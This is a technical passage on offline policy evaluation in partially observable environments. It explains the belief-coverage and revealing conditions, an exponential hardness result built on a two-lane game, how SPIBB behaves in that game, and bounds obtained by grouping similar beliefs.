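Zhang and Jiang express this requirement as separate conditions on what happens before and after each step. Suppose half of all pumps are worn, wear never changes, and an inspection is right 80% of the time.

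The condition on the past is called belief coverage. Let $b(\tau_{h-1})$ be the belief at step $h$, written as a column of probabilities, given the history $\tau_{h-1}$ before the current observation. Belief coverage requires that the matrix

$$\Sigma_{h}=\mathbb E^{\pi_\beta}\big[b(\tau_{h-1})\,b(\tau_{h-1})^{\top}\big]$$

has a smallest singular value of at least $1/C_{\mathcal H}$ at every step before the last, for some constant $C_{\mathcal H}$. In other words, the baseline's histories must lead to sufficiently varied beliefs. After one inspection, the belief that a pump is worn is either 80% or 20%, which gives a smallest singular value of 0.18 and a constant of 5.6. If there had been no inspection, the belief would always be 50%, the smallest singular value would be zero, and the condition would fail. The log would then show the effect of servicing an average pump, but not how the effect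 differs between worn and sound ones.

The condition on what comes afterwards is called revealing. In its single-step form, the current observation must carry information about the current state. Let $\mathbb O_h$ be the table of observation probabilities, with one column per hidden state. The condition is

$$\Big\|\big(\mathbb O_h^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbb O_h\mathbf 1)^{-1}\,\mathbb O_h\big)^{-1}\Big\|_1\le C_{\mathcal O},$$

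where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and the norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. For two states and an inspection that is right with probability $p$, the left side equals $1/(2p-1)^2$. It is 1 for a perfect inspection, 2.8 at 80% accuracy and 100 at 55%. At 50% the inspection is worthless, and no constant is large enough.

The multi-step form is usually easier to satisfy. It replaces the current observation with the whole future $f_h$, which consists of all observations and actions from step $h$ to the end. The table $\mathbb O_h$ becomes

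$$U_h(f,s)=\Pr{}^{\pi_\beta}(f_h=f\mid s_h=s),$$

and the constant becomes $C_{\mathcal F}$. If the current observation is blank but an 80% accurate inspection follows, the single-step condition fails and the multi-step constant is 2.8. With two inspections still to come, it falls to 1.9.

The future includes the baseline's actions, so $U_h$ depends on the baseline as well as the environment. This dependence matters little if the baseline has no memory, but a great deal if it does.

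Zhang and Jiang also use an action-coverage constant $C_{\mathcal A}$, which requires the baseline to take every action with probability at least $1/C_{\mathcal A}$ after every history. Few sensible baselines do this. For example, the two-door baseline never opens a door when the lead is zero.

### When a fitted model is enough

The goal is an estimate that requires an amount of data only polynomial in the horizon $H$ and these constants. Zhang and Jiang first rule this out for a large group of methods they call model-free. They define a method as model-free if it looks up the new policy's action probabilities only for histories in the log, as importance sampling does.

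The proof uses a game with two actions, L and R, and a baseline that chooses between them at random. Only the choice at the second-to-last step affects the return, and L earns 1 while R earns 0. Two new policies behave identically after any history that contains an R. If no R has occurred, both choose L until the second-to-last step, where one chooses L again and the other chooses R, so their returns are 1 and 0. In a game of 22 steps, an evaluator can tell them apart only if the log contains a game that starts with 20 consecutive Ls, which happens about once in a million games.

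All the constants in this game are small, and the rules are fully known. Anyone who can simulate the game with both policies sees the difference immediately. In safe policy improvement, the user normally has the new policy as a program and can run it on any history, real or invented, so the user need not accept this restriction.

Zhang and Jiang's model-based method makes use of this freedom. It starts with a set $\mathcal M$ of candidate POMDPs, one of which must be correct, and removes those that violate the revealing condition. It then selects the candidate under which the log is most probable, and computes the new policy's return in that model. With single-step revealing, the error is at most

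$$O\left(H^2\,C_{\mathcal O}^2\,C_{\mathrm{eff}}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories. $C_{\mathrm{eff}}$ compares the model's errors in situations the new policy meets with its errors in situations the baseline meets. It equals 1 if the two policies are the same and is never more than $C_{\mathcal A}C_{\mathcal H}$. It can also be finite when $C_{\mathcal A}$ is not, because actions that neither policy takes don't affect it. This suits SPIBB, which never introduces new actions.

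The table summarises when polynomially many trajectories are enough.

| Policies | Method | Single-step revealing | Multi-step revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a memory | model-free or model-based | yes | yes |
| Only the new policy has a memory | model-free | no | no |
| Only the new policy has a memory | model-based | yes | yes |
| Both have a memory | model-free | no | no |
| Both have a memory | model-based | yes | open in 2025 |

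A baseline without memory can produce a log that is good enough to evaluate policies with memory. An action affects the hidden state in the same way however the policy chose it, so a correct model of the hidden state works for either kind of policy.

The result also has an advantage over the importance-sampling test. The only random step in the proof is how closely the fitted model reproduces the distribution of logged trajectories. The error bound therefore holds for all new policies at once, and the user could choose a policy with the same data that evaluates it. (Zhang and Jiang do not discuss this use, but it follows from their proof.)

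Turning the bound into a permitted loss $\zeta$ would be difficult, because the $O$ notation omits a constant and the user must know a limit on $C_{\mathcal O}$ in advance to remove unsuitable candidates. The amount of data required grows with $H^4$ and $C_{\mathcal O}^4$, so reducing inspection accuracy from 80% to 55% multiplies it by about 1.7 million. This is only an upper bound, so the true requirement may be much lower.

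The choice of candidate models can also make evaluation fail. Hidden states are a modelling device, and nobody can count the ones in a real pump, so a candidate may have extra ones. Zhang and Jiang show that extra states can cause harm even when some candidate predicts every observation correctly. In their example, the true environment has a single state at every step before the last, but both candidates have a hidden state that records all past actions. One candidate predicts everything correctly, and the other is wrong only about what happens after an unbroken sequence of Rs. If the new policy always chooses R, the candidates predict different returns for it, and a log of random actions almost never contains the sequence needed to tell which is right. For baselines without memory, Zhang and Jiang restore the guarantee by requiring every candidate model to be revealing. The true environment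 then need not be revealing, provided that some candidate predicts its observations well.

### The two lanes

The case that matters most for controllers, where the baseline has a memory and single observations reveal too little, was left open. Zhang and Jiang conjectured that it was intractable, and *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026), a September preprint, proves this under their definition of revealing.

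The proof uses a game in which an agent moves along two lanes that look identical. At each step, it can continue in its lane, pass through a gate that puts it in lane 0, or pass through one that puts it in lane 1. All observations are blank until the end, when the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1.

The two possible environments differ only in which lane the agent enters if it continues at the first step. It enters lane 0 in the first environment and lane 1 in the second. The new policy always continues, so it earns 0.25 on average in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. To evaluate the policy to within 1/8, the learner has to find out which environment produced the log.

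The baseline chooses its first action at random. After that, it remembers only whether it has passed a gate and, if so, which kind it passed last:

| Baseline's memory | Continue | Gate to lane 0 | Gate to lane 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no gate so far | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| last gate led to lane 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| last gate led to lane 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Once the agent has passed a gate, its first step no longer matters, because the last gate determines its lane in both environments. Only games without any gates contain information about the first step. Their share is

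$$p_H=\frac13\Big(\frac23\Big)^{H-2}.$$

Still, all the constants stay small however long the game is. Every action has probability at least 1/6, so $C_{\mathcal A}=6$. In either environment, the past actions determine the lane and each lane has probability at least 1/3, so $C_{\mathcal H}=3$.

The multi-step revealing constant is at most 35/9, or about 3.9, because the baseline tends to repeat its last gate. In the environment where continuing at the first step leads to lane 0, an agent in lane 1 must have got there through a gate, so the baseline chooses the lane-1 gate next with probability 2/3, compared with only 1/6 from lane 0. The baseline's next action is good evidence of the current lane, even though the observations are blank. Zhang and Jiang also propose a version of the condition that weights states by how often the baseline visits them, and it holds with a constant of 9.

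A baseline without memory could not have satisfied the condition in this way. If it chose uniformly at random, its later actions would be unrelated to the lane. Only the final reward would carry information, and only in the rare games without further gates. For a 24-step game, $C_{\mathcal F}$ would then be about $10^{11}$, which would make the problem clear. When the baseline has a memory, the condition measures a correlation produced by how the baseline chooses actions. It shows that the log identifies the current lane, but evaluating the new policy requires knowing where the first step led.

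### How much data the two lanes require

Jajoo derives the best possible estimator for this problem. It discards every game with a gate and estimates that the first step led to lane 1 if more of the remaining games have a final reward of 1 than 0, and to lane 0 if fewer do. It breaks ties with a coin flip. To be right 90% of the time, it needs the following number of games.

| Steps | Games without a gate | Logged games needed |
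|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 7 | 43 |
| 8 | 1 in 34 | 219 |
| 12 | 1 in 173 | 1,110 |
| 16 | 1 in 876 | 5,618 |
| 20 | 1 in 4,434 | 28,441 |
| 24 | 1 in 22,445 | 143,982 |

Each additional step multiplies the requirement by about 1.5. In simulations with 512 logs for each length, the estimator failed in 8.6% to 10.2% of cases, close to the predicted 10%.

No algorithm can do better, even with unlimited computing power, because the two environments produce games with gates in exactly the same proportions. The exponential amount of data that importance sampling needs is therefore not a flaw specific to that method here. Other methods can avoid it in many problems, but in this one every method needs exponentially many logged games.

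Two variations confirm that missing information is the cause. If the learner could observe the lane at the second step, four games would be enough, whatever their length. If the new policy itself played the games, seven would be enough.

Jajoo reports that the proof checker Lean 4 has verified the main results, but their scope is narrow. The revealing condition averages over all histories that lead to the same state, so it mixes games that entered a lane through a gate with games that never passed one. A stronger condition that had to hold after each history separately might still allow efficient evaluation. The game is also a worst case built for the proof, and Jajoo does not present it as typical of navigation problems.

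Treating the baseline's memory as part of the hidden state does not avoid the problem. The baseline then has no memory beyond the state, so Zhang and Jiang's positive result for memoryless baselines might seem to apply. But "no gate so far" becomes a state of its own, which the log rarely contains at late steps. The same difficulty now appears in the belief coverage constant, which rises from 3 to at least 15,000 by step 23.

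### What SPIBB would do in the two lanes

SPIBB does not have to evaluate any particular policy, so Jajoo's result does not directly determine how well SPIBB would do. The following figures are illustrative and are calculated from the rules of the game. The state is the baseline's memory and the time step, the log contains 10,000 games of 24 steps, and the threshold is $N_\wedge=20$.

The log contains the state "no gate so far" at step 24 only 0.45 times on average, so there is a 64% chance that it never occurs. From about step 11, the log already contains fewer uses of each gate in this state than the threshold of 20, so SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities for the gates. Continuing then keeps its probability of 2/3, so in games without a gate the new policy behaves exactly like the baseline from that step on.

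This does no harm in Jajoo's game, which shows that a good policy can be easy to find even when another particular policy is very hard to evaluate. Taking the gate to lane 1 and staying there earns 0.75 in both environments, the best possible return. The log contains hundreds of records of each action this requires, so SPIBB would find such a policy and improve on the baseline's 0.50.

A small change to the rewards removes this alternative. Suppose every game with a gate has a return of 0.5, and a game without one has a return of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Always continuing is then either the best policy or the worst, depending on the environment. The SPIBB policy reaches the end without a gate in at most about 0.5% of games, so its return is within 0.003 of the baseline's 0.50 in both environments. SPIBB avoids the potential loss of 0.5 but misses the potential gain. It would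 need about 1.8 million games before all the relevant counts exceeded the threshold.

### Grouping nearby beliefs

One response to such requirements is to pool histories that are similar but not equivalent. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) does this by grouping all possible beliefs so that each is within $L_1$ distance $\varepsilon$ of its group's centre. The log then needs to contain beliefs from each group the new policy reaches, but it doesn't need to contain the same histories.

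Grouping similar beliefs can greatly reduce the number of situations the log must cover. A belief about whether a pump is worn is a single probability, so about ten groups are enough if each belief may differ from its group's centre by up to 5 percentage points. By comparison, there are 524,288 possible pump histories with ten observations. The number of groups doesn't grow with the horizon, but it can grow exponentially with the number of hidden states.

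Pooling is justified only if similar beliefs lead to similar behaviour and similar returns. Zhu and Lu assume that the policy satisfies

$$\|\pi(b_1)-\pi(b_2)\|_1\le L_\pi\|b_1-b_2\|_1,$$

and that its value function satisfies a similar condition with a constant $L_V$. The optimal value function always meets the second condition, with a constant of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$.

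For a method that fits a value function from a set $\mathcal F$ of candidates, they bound the error of the estimated return by

$$\frac{\sqrt{C(\varepsilon)}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\sqrt{\frac{32R_{\max}^4}{n(1-\gamma)^4}\log\frac{2|\mathcal F|}{\delta}}+L_{\mathcal E}\,\varepsilon}\;+\;L_\phi\,\varepsilon .$$

$C(\varepsilon)$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a group of beliefs and how often that action and group appear together in the log. $L_{\mathcal E}$ and $L_\phi$ depend on the smoothness constants. Smaller groups reduce the terms containing $\varepsilon$ but usually increase $C(\varepsilon)$, because the log is more likely to miss some of them.

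The bound is finite where comparing whole histories would give no guarantee, but it requires a huge amount of data. With $\gamma=0.95$, rewards between 0 and 1, a thousand candidate functions and $\delta=0.05$, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 20 requires almost nine trillion records, even with perfect coverage and no penalty for grouping. The error also shrinks slowly as the log grows. In one of Zhu and Lu's examples, which assumes a particular kind of smooth belief space, halving the error takes 256 times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

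The method also requires each record to contain two independent continuations from the same belief, which means resetting the system and repeating the step. A simulator can do this, but an ordinary log contains only one continuation of each history.

### What the smoothness assumptions exclude

Policies that change abruptly have a large $L_\pi$. In the two-door game, the improved policy listens when the tiger has an 85% chance of being behind the more likely door and opens a door when that chance is 97%, so its $L_\pi$ must be at least 8. The best policy listens at 97% and opens a door at 99.5%, so its $L_\pi$ must be at least 40. SPIBB tends to produce abrupt changes because it gives all the free probability in each state to one action. Zhu and Lu acknowledge that the constants can be exponentially large in the worst case, but argue that policies with such large constants are usually bad.

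Similar beliefs may also diverge after the same observation. Zhu and Lu give an example with two hidden states and an observation that is common in the first state and rare in the second. With one choice of numbers, this observation raises an observer's probability for the first state from 2% to 50%, while an observer who starts at 0% stays there. Averaged over all observations, one step at most doubles the distance between two beliefs, and the proof relies on this average.

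The assumption that seems most restrictive for a learner concerns the candidate value functions. They too must be smooth in the true belief, which the learner does not know. In the two lanes, suppose that the first step leads to lane 0. Continuing at the first step and taking the gate to lane 0 then result in the same belief, so every candidate function must give them the same value. But in the other environment, the correct function gives them 0.75 and 0.25. A learner who considers both environments possible needs both functions, and no single set can contain both and satisfy the assumption. The assumption therefore supplies the very fact that the log is missing. (This is an inference from the two papers' definitions. Jajoo notes only that results of this kind need not apply to the game.)

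Zhu and Lu also analyse a second method, which does not need repeated steps. The choices of both the baseline and the new policy must depend almost entirely on the last $T$ observations and actions. In the worst case, the coverage requirement grows exponentially with $T$ instead of with the whole horizon. This method assumes nothing about how quickly the past stops affecting beliefs, so it could apply to a pump that never changes, as long as the maintenance schedule has a short memory.

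Controllers that store the last few observations satisfy this condition, but many others do not. The two-door baseline violates it because recent sounds alone don't determine its lead, and the two-lane baseline violates it because it can keep a gate in memory for the rest of the game.

### Why the baseline's memory is both necessary and costly

Leaving out the memory would remove the data requirement but make the comparison wrong. Suppose SPIBB ran on the original two-lane game with only the time step as its state. Every action leads to the next time step, and the average final reward in the log is about 0.50, so every policy has a return of about 0.50 in the estimated model, with thousands of records supporting that estimate. If SPIBB breaks ties in favour of continuing, it returns the policy that always continues, however much data it has. In the first environment, that policy earns 0.25,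 half as much as the baseline.

Including the memory prevents this mistake by separating games without a gate from the others. It also shows how little evidence there is, since a log of 10,000 games contains, on average, fewer than one that can be used to evaluate always continuing. The thousands of records in the smaller model came almost entirely from games that had passed a gate, which were irrelevant to this policy.

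This difficulty arises only for the new policy, since the baseline's return can be read directly from the log. A second log from a simpler policy might make the new policy easier to evaluate, if the environment is revealing under that simpler policy. But someone would have to run the simpler policy first, and it might perform much worse than the baseline, as in the two-door game without the count.
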